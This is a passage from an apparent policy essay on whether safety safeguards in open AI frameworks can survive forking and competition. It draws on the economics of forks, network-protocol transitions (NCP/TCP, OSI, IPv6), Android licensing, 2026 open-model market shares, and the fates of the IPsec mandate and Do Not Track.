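Safeguards of this sort are the most likely to survive copying because they need no enforcement. But an adopter may be able to keep the useful part and remove the rest, for example by keeping the log for debugging and deleting the code that sends a copy to an outside auditor. The safeguard may also stop being useful. If better tools let developers find faults without a log, keeping one becomes ordinary overhead.

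In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter discuss a related strategy for internet security, which they call bundling complements. They propose combining DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that a record from the internet's address directory is genuine, with a record that tells browsers to connect to a website only over a secure connection. An attacker could hide or forge such a record in the ordinary directory, so it has little value without DNSSEC. A website that wanted the record would therefore have a reason to adopt DNSSEC too. Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira, in *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?*, also treat bundling as a way to help a technology through the period when it has few users.

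DNSSEC and the secure-connection record belong together because one doesn't work properly without the other. But if a framework's developers merely ship a safeguard in the same package as a popular tool, an open licence lets anyone take the tool and leave out the safeguard.

### What a fork costs

Open-source developers traditionally saw forking as a last resort because it splits a community and duplicates work. On GitHub the word now covers any public copy of a project, and most people who make one only want to propose a change to the original. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, searched GitHub's 47 million forks for "hard forks", which are developed separately from the original, and found 15,306. Nearly half outlived the original project, and about 44 percent became inactive. The fork and the original both stayed active for long in fewer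 than one case in ten.

Better-known forks have done better. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, examined 220 forks mentioned in the English Wikipedia. Both projects continued in 43.6 percent of cases, only the fork in 29.8 percent and only the original in 13.8 percent. Most of the originals that stopped had already shut down or looked likely to when the fork began, so the forks had not driven them out. Wikipedia is also more likely to mention a fork that succeeded. Prospects look worse for less famous projects. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) finds that people rarely use forks to continue failed projects, even though the failed projects it examined had a median of 400 forks.

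Successful forks are rare, but that doesn't show that safety features are secure. These studies looked for public projects with their own development, and Zhou and colleagues also required at least three "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes. All of them would miss a company that deletes a filter from its private copy. That copy can serve the company without attracting a community, taking a new name or outliving the original.

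A fork does need to keep up with the original's fixes. In *Code forking in open-source software*, Ernst, Easterbrook and Mylopoulos (2010) interviewed the leaders of DrProject, a fork of the project-management program Trac. The leaders worried about getting Trac's latest bug fixes and security patches. They had also lost Trac's developer community and had to run a project themselves.

Many forks miss fixes made in the original project. PANDA, a tool for analysing software, began as a fork of the emulator QEMU and developed separately for more than a decade. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, found that it still contained a serious flaw that QEMU had fixed. They traced known flaws from 7,162 projects to 2.2 million forks that might have inherited them, then checked 195 cases in popular forks by hand. In 135 of these, the flaw was serious and still unpatched, though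 the forks' maintainers had confirmed only nine.

Actively maintained forks can keep up fairly well with the original project. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,820 of them and followed 33,767 changes from creation, through acceptance by the original project, to adoption by the last fork that took them. The median change took just over three days, but the slowest tenth took more than 50. Waiting for forks to pull in the changes made up 73 percent of the total delay. These times leave out changes that a fork never adopted. Some of those were important, since the researchers reviewed 153 possible security gaps and confirmed 83 as potential vulnerabilities.

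The upkeep also depends on how much the fork differs from the original. PANDA's developers were building something new, whereas a company that only wants to remove a filter may have to change a few lines and repeat the change after each update. If the original has a setting that turns the filter off, F is close to zero. A careless operator can also avoid the upkeep by never installing updates and accepting the risk of a break-in. For a small local safeguard, the cost of forking is probably low for most adopters, and lowest for those who worry least about security.

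### Whether AI makes forks cheaper

Some developers think AI has already removed the main objection to forking, which is that a fork loses the free labour of the original's contributors. Wildpines' blog post *Fork Everything* (2026) describes replacing a 200,000-star framework with 5,000 lines of Python. It argues that contributors' labour is worth much less when a coding agent can build what a company needs in an afternoon. A rewrite like this drops every safeguard that nobody asks the agent to rebuild, but it can still connect to the original framework's network if it uses the same communication protocol.

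One developer's experience doesn't establish the general cost, but studies of backporting are consistent with it. Backporting means adapting a patch from one version of a program to another, and a fork needs much the same work to keep up with the original. *BackportBench* (2025) tested automated methods on this task in several programming languages. The best, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, successfully adapted 70.8 percent of the patches. Current models are much stronger.

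*SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and fix faults in operating-system kernels, explains why this task suits automation. The original patch already contains the right repair, so the program only has to transfer it. Writing a new repair is harder. On 80 difficult kernel crashes, language models produced a correct fix at most 6 percent of the time. This difference helps people who fork a project to remove its safeguards, because they can let the original developers write the fixes and use AI to copy them.

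It is less clear what happens after AI has changed the code. Four studies from 2026 examined how code written by agents is maintained, and their results conflict.

- *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) used four benchmarks and four leading models to compare follow-up tasks on code written by agents and by people. Agents' code more often lowered the success rate, partly because it behaved in subtly different ways.
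- *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code after projects had accepted it. Lines written by agents needed corrections at a 49 percent higher rate than lines written by people, mostly to fix bugs, although their overall maintenance burden was not consistently higher.
- *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted contributions for 90 days. None of the five coding agents it covered created more follow-up work per changed line than human contributors did. Projects undid changes by one agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often as people's changes, and those by another, Codex, about half as often.
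- *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) had agents make several changes in a row. They did worse when building on earlier changes by agents than on changes by human developers, and the gap widened as the changes accumulated. It more than doubled when the earlier work also had to keep functioning.

The methods may explain some of the disagreement. Ninety days of follow-up can miss problems that emerge only after many rounds of changes, and human reviewers had rejected the worst contributions before the 90 days began. None of the four studies measured the cost of maintaining a fork. Still, the problems they found mainly concern code that agents change repeatedly, and removing a safeguard usually takes only a small change. AI has probably reduced F for this kind of fork, perhaps by a lot. In the illustration, if F fell from 3 to 1, a local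 safeguard that cost 2 would become worth removing.

AI could also make safeguards less burdensome to use, for example by helping filters block fewer harmless requests. That would lower c, and the safeguard might survive even as forking became easier.

### Starting a safeguard that others must enforce

Mutual enforcement depends less on how hard it is to fork, but it needs enough participants to start. In the simplest version of Ozment and Schechter's model of this problem, everyone gets the same benefit B(x) from a security technology when a share x of users has adopted it, and everyone has the same adoption cost c. People adopt only when B(x) is greater than c, so excess inertia can keep a technology with few users from spreading.

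The share needed to get past this point depends on how the benefit grows. Ozment and Schechter used a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

and M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted. As an illustration, let M be 3 and the cost of adopting be 1. Adoption then sustains itself once 9 percent of users have the technology. If the benefit grew in a straight line instead, the figure would be 33 percent.

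Technologies that prove who sent a message face an additional problem. Suppose Bob has adopted signed email and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but it may be genuine if she hasn't adopted signing, and Bob may not know whether she has. If he accepts unsigned messages, he gets little protection, but if he rejects them, he loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted signing. In the network of 150 users, rejecting unsigned messages reduces a user's network value from 15 to 1 when only ten users sign, and from 15 to 14 when 140 do.

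Ozment and Schechter described six ways to start adoption. A government could require the technology of everyone, or only of certain groups, such as banks and its own agencies. Developers could bundle it with something people want, or make it useful inside a single organisation before anyone outside adopts it. Groups of users could agree to adopt together, and a sponsor could pay some of the cost. A dominant open framework could help with several of these, especially by distributing the technology to many users at once, but users would still have to start refusing connections that don't use it.

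SSH, a secure way to control a computer remotely, shows how a single organisation can help a security tool get adopted. It offered much the same commands as the insecure tools it replaced. Most people used it to reach machines belonging to their own employer, so the employer could require it and get nearly the full benefit immediately. SSH software also remembered which machines had proved their identity before, which solved much of Bob's problem.

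Secure web connections spread more slowly at first. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Credit card companies required online merchants to use secure connections, which produced high coverage among merchants, but most other websites didn't follow. By 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names. IPsec, which can protect any internet traffic, also remained mostly inside organisations. Companies used it for private connections to their own networks, which gave outsiders no reason to adopt it.

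For DNSSEC, Ozment and Schechter expected that government requirements, subsidies and bundling would together produce widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they weren't sure how quickly. Sixteen years later, in June 2022, only about 6 percent of the million most popular domains had it fully set up, according to NLnet, a foundation that funds internet projects. DNSSEC had an official standard and government support, but NLnet mainly blames the slow adoption on a step in which the domain's operator has to pass information to another organisation, often by hand.

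### Google's gate around Android

A gatekeeper can avoid the starting problem if it already controls something that everyone wants. Google did this with Android. It publishes the source code of each new version, so anyone can make a fork. But that code doesn't include Google's own apps, and a phone maker needs a licence from Google to install them. The most important of these apps is the Play Store, where users get most of their other apps.

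According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), a manufacturer had to sign an "anti-fragmentation agreement" to get the Play Store and Google's search app. The agreement required all the manufacturer's Android devices, even those with none of Google's apps, to meet Google's compatibility standard and pass a series of tests.

That last condition made the penalty much larger. Suppose a manufacturer sells ten phone models and gains 10 from having the Play Store on each. If the rule covered only phones with the store, selling one incompatible phone would lose the company 10. If the rule covers everything the company sells, the same phone puts all 100 at risk.

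Amazon met this obstacle when it looked for companies to make devices running Fire OS, its incompatible fork of Android. Six of the largest manufacturers refused, telling Amazon that making them would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Fire OS had other problems, including the lack of the Play Store. Google was also adding functions to its closed interfaces, which many apps needed to work properly. As the gap between these interfaces and the open code grew over the years, a copy of Android's code became less valuable commercially, though anyone could still make one.

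Google's terms protected compatibility and its own business, not safety, but a gatekeeper could use the same method to preserve a safeguard. The gatekeeper would have to keep something valuable closed, as Google did and as Goertzel's proposed AI network would. Participants would also have to trust its choice of rules. The EU's General Court relied on Google's internal documents to find that one aim of Google's agreements was to deny incompatible forks a market.

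Competition law also limits how far a gatekeeper can go. The CJEU's press release, *Google Android* (2026), reports that in July 2026 the court dismissed Google's appeal and upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion for the agreements and other practices. Google had abused its position by stopping manufacturers of phones with its apps from also selling phones with incompatible forks. The ruling did not forbid compatibility requirements for the phones with Google's apps, which the European Commission had never challenged. A court might treat a rule that prevented serious harm differently, but the ruling complicates the lock-in proposal because a framework has to be dominant for its gate to matter much, and under EU law a dominant company has less freedom to use its gate against forks.

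The General Court suggested that Google could have protected its reputation with trademarks instead, by keeping the names "Google" and "Android" off incompatible devices. An AI framework's maintainers could likewise reserve its name for versions that include the safeguards. Customers who cared about safety could then look for that name, and anyone else could use a fork with a different one.

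## Rival stacks: past contests and the AI market

A gate like Google's works only if the product behind it already dominates, and competition may keep any product from dominating. In AI, the competitors are often whole stacks, which are sets of layers that people use together, such as a model, the library that runs it and the protocol that connects it to other systems. The historical record isn't a reliable guide to how often one stack wins outright, because historians mostly write about the contests that turned out to matter. But computer networking went through several such contests, with very different results.

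### The shutdown of NCP

ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, began operating in 1969. Its computers exchanged data through a protocol called the Network Control Program (NCP), which was designed for a single network. In the 1970s the department was also building radio and satellite networks, which NCP couldn't handle. Its researchers therefore developed TCP/IP, a pair of protocols that could join different kinds of networks.

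If only one site had switched from NCP to TCP/IP, it would have lost contact with all the others, a situation that produces excess inertia. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set a deadline of 1 January 1983 for every site to switch. Until then, relay computers that used both protocols would pass logins, files and mail between computers that had only NCP and those that had only TCP/IP. Postel estimated the relays' load by multiplying the sizes of these two groups. If 200 computers had split evenly, the load would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. His projection, which he called speculative, peaked at 3,825 because he expected many sites to run both protocols for a while.

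The network's operator could enforce the deadline because it controlled the switches that carried the traffic. The trade publication BTW Media describes a rehearsal on 1 October 1982, when the switches rejected NCP messages for four hours and returned a notice to senders that the connection was "administratively prohibited". Day-long tests followed in November and December. After the deadline, sites needed permission to keep using NCP. A list from January 1983 had 44 addresses with permission, nearly all with an expiry date.

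The change from NCP to TCP/IP was less sudden than its reputation suggests. In early February 1983, a survey of 328 listed addresses found that 183 accepted remote logins over TCP/IP, though many of the others may have been switched off. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, Bärwolff (2009) reads the plan and the progress reports as describing a process that ran from early 1982 to mid-1983.

The Defense Department once replaced an installed standard by rejecting the old traffic, and it could have made a safeguard compulsory in the same way. In the retention condition, rejecting that traffic pushed λ, the share of the network's value that a holdout loses, close to 1. But the department had only a few hundred computers to deal with and ran the one network that connected them, whereas nobody controls a point through which all AI systems must pass.

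### TCP/IP against OSI

TCP/IP's main competitor was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards meant to let computers of any make exchange data. Representatives of the British computer industry proposed the project in 1977 as an alternative to the closed systems of IBM and the telephone monopolies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took it on.

By the mid-1980s OSI seemed certain to win. Its supporters included General Motors, the computer makers Digital Equipment and Honeywell, the European Economic Community and governments on three continents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*. IBM also invested in it, though its representatives steered the committees toward IBM's interests. Even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, switched its support to OSI. The Defense Department accepted a 1985 recommendation to move to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department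 required OSI in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990.

OSI's committees tried to complete their specifications before anyone had built working versions. The computer engineers wanted the network to route each packet of data separately, while the telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. They settled the dispute by including both designs, which made OSI larger and harder to implement. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began looking after the internet's protocols in 1986, followed principles that one of its leaders summarised as "rough consensus and running code". It expected a proposal to come with a working implementation, and its engineers revised specifications as they tested and used them.

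TCP/IP was also free. The US government had paid the University of California, Berkeley to build it into the operating system Unix, whereas equipment makers had to buy OSI's standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time.

Noel Chiappa, a veteran internet engineer, thinks the usual story overstates the role of the committees. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) credits much of TCP/IP's success to its head start in users. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) note in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that by the early 1990s many of the committees designing OSI were organising their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. The growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 then settled the contest, and the official requirements to use OSI faded away.

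By the mid-1990s the OSI protocols had effectively disappeared from use, despite official backing. A purchasing rule is a much weaker tool than a switch that rejects traffic. An agency could buy a computer with OSI software and go on using TCP/IP.

X.509, a format for digital certificates, survived the OSI effort that produced it and is now essential to secure connections on the internet. A safeguard can therefore outlive the stack it was made for if the winning side finds it useful. A winning stack can also spread weaknesses. TCP/IP had no way to check where a packet really came from, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer, and every network that adopted the protocols had the same problem.

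### IPv4 and IPv6

TCP/IP's engineers have had far more trouble replacing a part of their own stack. By 1992 they could see that version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) had limits in routing and addressing that its designers hadn't anticipated. The internet's senior technical board recommended replacing it with a protocol from OSI, and the engineers revolted. IEEE Spectrum attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, disagrees in *OSI*. He thinks OSI's protocol had a reasonable chance until the board chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

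The IETF then developed IPv6, which became a standard in 1998. IPv6 carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it now serves around half of internet users. IPv4 and IPv6 have coexisted for 28 years because they are incompatible. A computer with only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to pay for the new version while keeping the old one. They gained little until others adopted it too. By this time the internet consisted of many independent networks, and nobody could turn off IPv4 for all of them.

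IPv4 and IPv6 are successive versions from one organisation, not commercial rivals. Even so, two AI protocols could coexist for the same reason these do, with most agents supporting both to avoid losing contact with anyone. If only one of them required a safeguard, an attacker could choose the other. Engineers know this problem from older security protocols, where support for an outdated version gives attackers a way in.

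### AI models in late 2026

Closed models are the most capable. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model built in-house, and published scores for Ergo and a dozen other models. The table shows seven models' percentage scores on three tests. Amazon (2026) drew the first test from its own businesses and kept the data out of Ergo's training. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench Science are public tests of coding and scientific computing, respectively.

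| Model | Maker | Weights | Amazon's software tasks | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 78.7 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
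| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu AI (China) | Open | 44.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Open | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |

The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on DeepSWE but got only about half the best closed model's score on the science test. Among open models, it led on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported, while Ergo led on all three of Amazon's private tests. The strongest open weights are therefore probably still Chinese, although Ergo is a serious American alternative. Mozilla estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

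Usage figures vary by platform. On Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to the journalist 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 3 August 2026, while American models processed 9.17 trillion. It also reports that usage of one new DeepSeek model quadrupled within that week.

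### Three leaders in three years

The lead among open models has changed hands repeatedly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026, mostly through Hugging Face. Europe led first, entirely because of two models from Mistral. The United States took over with Meta's Llama 3, and China took over in 2025 with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. At each stage, the leading region had more than half of all downloads and more than half of new derivatives, which are models made by adapting existing ones.

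Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 percent to 69 percent over roughly the same period.

Qwen may be harder to displace. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes increasing returns to adoption among China's open models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* predicts that Qwen's advantage "will take year(s) to unwind". But Meta lost most of its lead in a year and a half, and even if the prediction about Qwen is right, a safeguard that depended on Qwen's popularity might last only a few years.

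Download counts also overstate Qwen's dominance. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Many of these are automatic downloads of small models by testing software. Measured by text processed on OpenRouter, the leading makers of open models in January 2026 were DeepSeek, with 31 percent, and Xiaomi, with 27 percent. Meta, which had led a year earlier with 37 percent, no longer had a model in the top ten.

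The national stacks overlap, too. In the first seven months of 2026, most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released were Chinese models they had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips. This finding comes from a Hugging Face report, as cited in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. An American company that chooses an American open model may therefore still depend on decisions that a Chinese laboratory made in training.

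### Whether libraries and protocols concentrate more

Rival model makers often share everything underneath the model. Amazon's Ergo, for instance, runs on vLLM and SGLang, the most popular tools for running open-weight models according to TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The table compares the available measures of concentration. Its figures for the lower layers come from *Open Source and the Future of AI* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026).

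| Layer | Leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, by adaptation | Qwen | 69% of new derivatives |
| Open models, by use on OpenRouter | DeepSeek | 31% of text processed |
| Library for building and training models | PyTorch | Over 90% of AI research |
| Software for managing clusters of computers | Kubernetes | 58% of organisations, for their AI work |
| Protocol for connecting agents to tools | MCP | No comparable figure; OpenAI and Google support it |

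These shares measure different things, and Carter and Hermansen work for the Linux Foundation, which hosts PyTorch and has a reason to emphasise its reach. If we take the shares at face value, PyTorch is more dominant than any open model, though Qwen's share of derivatives isn't far behind. They differ more in stability. PyTorch overtook Google's TensorFlow among researchers around 2019 and has stayed ahead, while three regions in turn have led in open models.

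Competition probably explains the difference. A better model gives its maker something to sell, so each company tries to replace the others' models every few months. A company gains much less from its own library or protocol, and it loses the benefit of everyone else's work on the shared one. Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation subsidiary that now manages MCP took over Google's rival project for communication between agents.

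This pattern is awkward for the lock-in proposal. Safety training, which can make a system refuse to help with a weapon, belongs to the model layer, where the lead is least stable. PyTorch has a stable lead, but it mainly does arithmetic and has no ready way to detect whether the numbers it multiplies belong to a recipe or a nerve agent. A check added to it would be a local feature that anyone could delete. That leaves the protocol layer, which also looked the most promising in the economic models.

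### National standards for agents

Governments are working on standards for AI agents, which could strengthen a shared protocol or split it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose stated aims are trusted adoption of agents and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". So far it has supported a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and authority, and asked for comments on agent security. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, is also developing agent standards. So is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that was one of the two bodies behind OSI.

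Bucknall and colleagues warn that standards developed through a slow formal process risk losing to industry standards, as OSI did. They are encouraged that NIST is working with the companies that already develop protocols. A government that adopted an existing protocol and required its safeguards in public contracts would have a better chance of success than the Commerce Department had in 1988, because the protocol would already have users.

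The greater danger is that countries will require incompatible safeguards. Carter and Hermansen report that participants at a Linux Foundation forum in February 2026 worried about this kind of fragmentation in systems for identifying agents. Agents using different protocols could still communicate through relays, like those ARPANET used in 1982. But a relay can pass on only what both protocols can express, so it might drop a proof of identity that one side requires.

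### What a rival stack does to coverage

If a share s of all systems use the safe framework, a fraction k of those keep its safeguard, and no other stack has one, then coverage is

c = s × k.

Suppose a framework had a 69 percent share, the same as Qwen's share of new derivatives, and every user kept the safeguard. Coverage would be 69 percent. Under the earlier assumptions of 10,000 systems and a 10 percent yearly chance of a leak from each unprotected one, the expected number of leaks would fall from 1,000 a year to 310. If a tenth of users removed the safeguard, coverage would be 62 percent and the expected number of leaks would be 379 a year, which is still a large reduction.

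The framework would do almost nothing to prevent weakest-link harm. If each unprotected system had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the 3,100 systems outside the framework would make one nearly certain. In the earlier table, 99.9 percent coverage still left a 10 percent yearly risk, and even that coverage would require all rivals together to hold no more than 0.1 percent of the market. They hold far more than that in every layer of the AI market.

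A safeguard could reach more users if rival stacks all included it than if only one dominant stack did. If three stacks each had a third of the market, all three included the safeguard and 90 percent of users kept it, coverage would be 90 percent, compared with 62 percent for the leading framework alone. Users would also have less reason to switch stacks to escape the safeguard. However, this approach requires cooperation between competing companies, and probably between the United States and China, and the lock-in proposal was supposed to make such cooperation unnecessary.

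Even if one framework displaced all its rivals, people could keep running copies of the rivals' open-weight models on their own machines for as long as they wanted, because those models don't need a network. By contrast, when ARPANET's switches began rejecting NCP, computers that ran only NCP could no longer reach anyone. The danger from the remaining copies depends on what the models can do. If the best open-weight models stay about four months behind closed ones, then once a closed model can help cause a catastrophe, governments and developers may have only a few months to prepare before anyone can download an equivalent.

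## Historical cases: safety features removed, weakened or ignored

A framework can become dominant and still lose a safeguard. Three examples from the internet are an encryption requirement in IPv6, a privacy setting in web browsers, and a protection in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections.

These are hand-picked cases of lost safeguards, so they show how safeguards disappear but not how often. Losses are also better documented, because people complain when a protection goes missing but rarely write about one that has worked for twenty years.

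### IPsec in IPv6

IPsec encrypts the data that two devices exchange and lets each device check that nobody has altered it. It works below the application level, so one implementation can protect everything a device sends, including email and web pages. Under the IETF's 2006 list of requirements for IPv6 devices, manufacturers had to include IPsec, but nobody had to turn it on.

The requirement also didn't ensure that devices could agree on secret keys automatically, which they need before they can encrypt anything. The 2006 rules required support for keys that administrators typed in by hand, but only recommended software that would agree on keys automatically, and they didn't settle which software to use. Typing in keys is practical only for a handful of devices. With a separate key for each pair, 1,000 devices would need 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 keys. Two devices that had never been in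 contact would have no key.

Manufacturers bore most of the cost of the IPsec requirement. Cheap sensors have much less memory and processing power to spare for IPsec than servers do. Patrick (2008) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which an engineer named Kevin objected to "mandatory cost factors" for devices that didn't need strict security and suggested requiring IPsec only in routing hardware.

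Another possible compromise was to exempt any device too small to run IPsec. Thomas Narten, who co-wrote the later rules, saw a difficulty: someone would have to decide which devices were too small. Often a device could run IPsec, and the question was whether IPsec was worth more than another feature that could use the same memory. In reply, Raj (2010) added that the IETF couldn't make applications choose a particular security protocol. Programs already had TLS and SSH, and ordinary computers used IPsec mainly for virtual private networks (VPNs), such as those that connect staff to their employer's systems.

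Defenders of the IPsec mandate were thinking about devices whose owners had made no arrangements with each other. An engineer who signed as Tony argued in 2008 that unless every device had the same security protocol, two products picked at random might have no secure way to communicate, and programmers would go back to dozens of separate methods that few people configured correctly. Tony saw no reason to change the rule for everyone to suit companies with closed networks, because they could ask their suppliers to leave IPsec out. Tony also predicted that vendors would never implement IPsec if the IETF only recommended it.

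The critics got their way in December 2011, when *IPv6 Node Requirements* (RFC 6434; Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten, 2011) changed the requirement to include IPsec from "must" to "should". In IETF documents, "should" means that a manufacturer may leave a feature out for a good reason. The document gave the examples of special-purpose devices that run so few applications that a simpler security method is enough, and sensors with too little computing power to justify the full system. It also noted that no single security protocol had proved ideal for everything and that IPsec was unlikely to displace the others. The new rules named a default protocol for agreeing on keys automatically, which the old rules lacked, but only for devices that included IPsec.

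The change probably made less difference than it sounds. Later that month, Gont (2011), who works on network security, wrote that the old mandate had been mostly "words on paper". Merike (2011) agreed that many IPv6 devices had gone without IPsec for years. But the mandate did have some force through purchasing. When another engineer argued that the 2006 document carried no official weight, Thomas Narten replied that two sets of US government purchasing rules for IPv6 equipment relied heavily on it. So companies that wanted to sell to the government had a reason to comply. Other buyers could impose the same condition, and the people drafting device requirements for RIPE, a forum of mostly European network operators, planned to keep IPsec mandatory for routers, ordinary computers and several other kinds of equipment.

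Tony's prediction doesn't seem to have come true. Beckman (2015), a participant in a network operators' mailing list, said that the vast majority of IPv6 devices on the internet had IPsec by then and that performance was no longer a problem. This is one person's impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because companies wanted IPsec for their VPNs. The software survived where customers wanted it, but the mandate never achieved its main purpose, which was to give any two devices a secure way to communicate that both could count on.

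IPsec would have been a mutually enforced feature if IPv6 devices had refused unprotected connections. They accepted them, and a device that began refusing them would have cut itself off from most of the network. IPsec was therefore a local feature, though manufacturers needed it to sell to a few large customers. In terms of the retention condition, other manufacturers could drop it without losing connections, facing a penalty or having to maintain a fork. An AI framework whose specification required a safeguard would be in much the same position if nobody checked that products included and used it.

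### Do Not Track

Do Not Track (DNT) was a very simple safeguard. A browser with the setting on adds the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sends, asking the recipient not to track the user. The idea dates from 2009, and in 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, formed a group to work on it. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of the specification, left open what a website had to do in response and warned that expressing a preference "does not imply that all recipients will comply".

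Browser makers could add the line at almost no cost, but websites and advertisers that honoured it would lose some of the money they made from tracking. The loss depended on how many people sent the request. Suppose a website earns half as much from an untracked visitor as from a tracked one. If 5 percent of visitors turn DNT on, honouring it costs the website 2.5 percent of its revenue. If 80 percent send it because their browser does so automatically, the website loses 40 percent. TechSpot's *Apache webserver patch set to ignore IE10's Do Not Track feature* reports that members of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group that included Microsoft, had agreed to honour DNT as long as browsers did not turn it on by default.

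In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on Do Not Track (DNT) by default. After protests, it put the choice on one of the first screens people saw when installing Windows 8. They could accept the "express settings", which included DNT, or click "customize" and turn it off.

Roy Fielding, who was helping to write the standard, thought this broke it. He was also a founder of Apache, the open-source software that about 60 percent of websites ran on, and he patched it. According to Apache's changelog, the standard configuration file in version 2.4.3 made the server delete the DNT line from Internet Explorer 10 requests, so the website's own software never saw it.

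Fielding defended the patch in comments to The Register, published in *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting*. He argued that the only purpose of DNT was to express a choice other than the default, and that it protected nobody unless recipients believed "a real human being" with a real preference had set it. Recipients can't tell a deliberate request from an automatic one, because the two are identical. If most requests were automatic, companies would ignore them all, and Microsoft customers who wanted the option would lose it.

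Critics of Roy Fielding's patch, which made Apache ignore Do Not Track (DNT) requests from Internet Explorer 10, pointed out that it also deleted the requests of people who had chosen DNT themselves. It took a decision away from website owners too. MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?* (2012) points out that a company that had promised in its privacy policy to honour DNT might have to change Apache's settings to keep its word. The journalist Tim Anderson noted, in *Adobe's Roy Fielding patches Apache to ignore IE10 Do Not Track*, that the draft standard let users express the preference indirectly, such as by choosing a high privacy setting. The phrase that ruled out "the choice of some vendor" was added to the draft only on 7 September 2012, after Microsoft had finished Windows 8. Anderson also observed that Fielding worked for Adobe, which sold digital marketing.

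Much of the dispute is about whether someone who clicks "express settings" has made a choice. Fielding's critics were right that the patch was too blunt, since it discarded thousands of real preferences along with the doubtful ones. But his prediction about incentives was reasonable, because the advertisers' promise had been easy to make only when they expected few people to use the setting.

The open project's community noticed the patch's change to a widely used default and undid it within weeks. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, reported the patch as a bug. Apache's record of the bug (2012) shows that Fielding closed the report on 11 September, declining to fix it, and that another participant reopened it about two hours later. Apache marked it as fixed on 9 October, and MediaPost's *Apache No Longer Negates IE10 Do-Not-Track Headers* (2012) reported the reversal the same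 day. The next version, 2.4.4, left Fielding's lines in the configuration file but commented them out, so the server ignored them. Even before the reversal, any administrator could delete the lines, and a server that kept an older configuration file was unaffected.

That did little for DNT itself. All the major browsers had the setting by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Yet in January 2019 the W3C closed the group because "adoption has not proceeded", as Jia (2019) wrote in a notice to its members. An early draft of the explanation blamed a shortage of W3C members willing to implement the standard. The W3C's Wendy Seltzer suggested that websites had been the unwilling ones, which fits the browsers' record better. The standard's final text also adopted Fielding's position on defaults. An ordinary browser must leave the preference unset until the user makes a choice,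 although picking a browser sold for its privacy may count as one.

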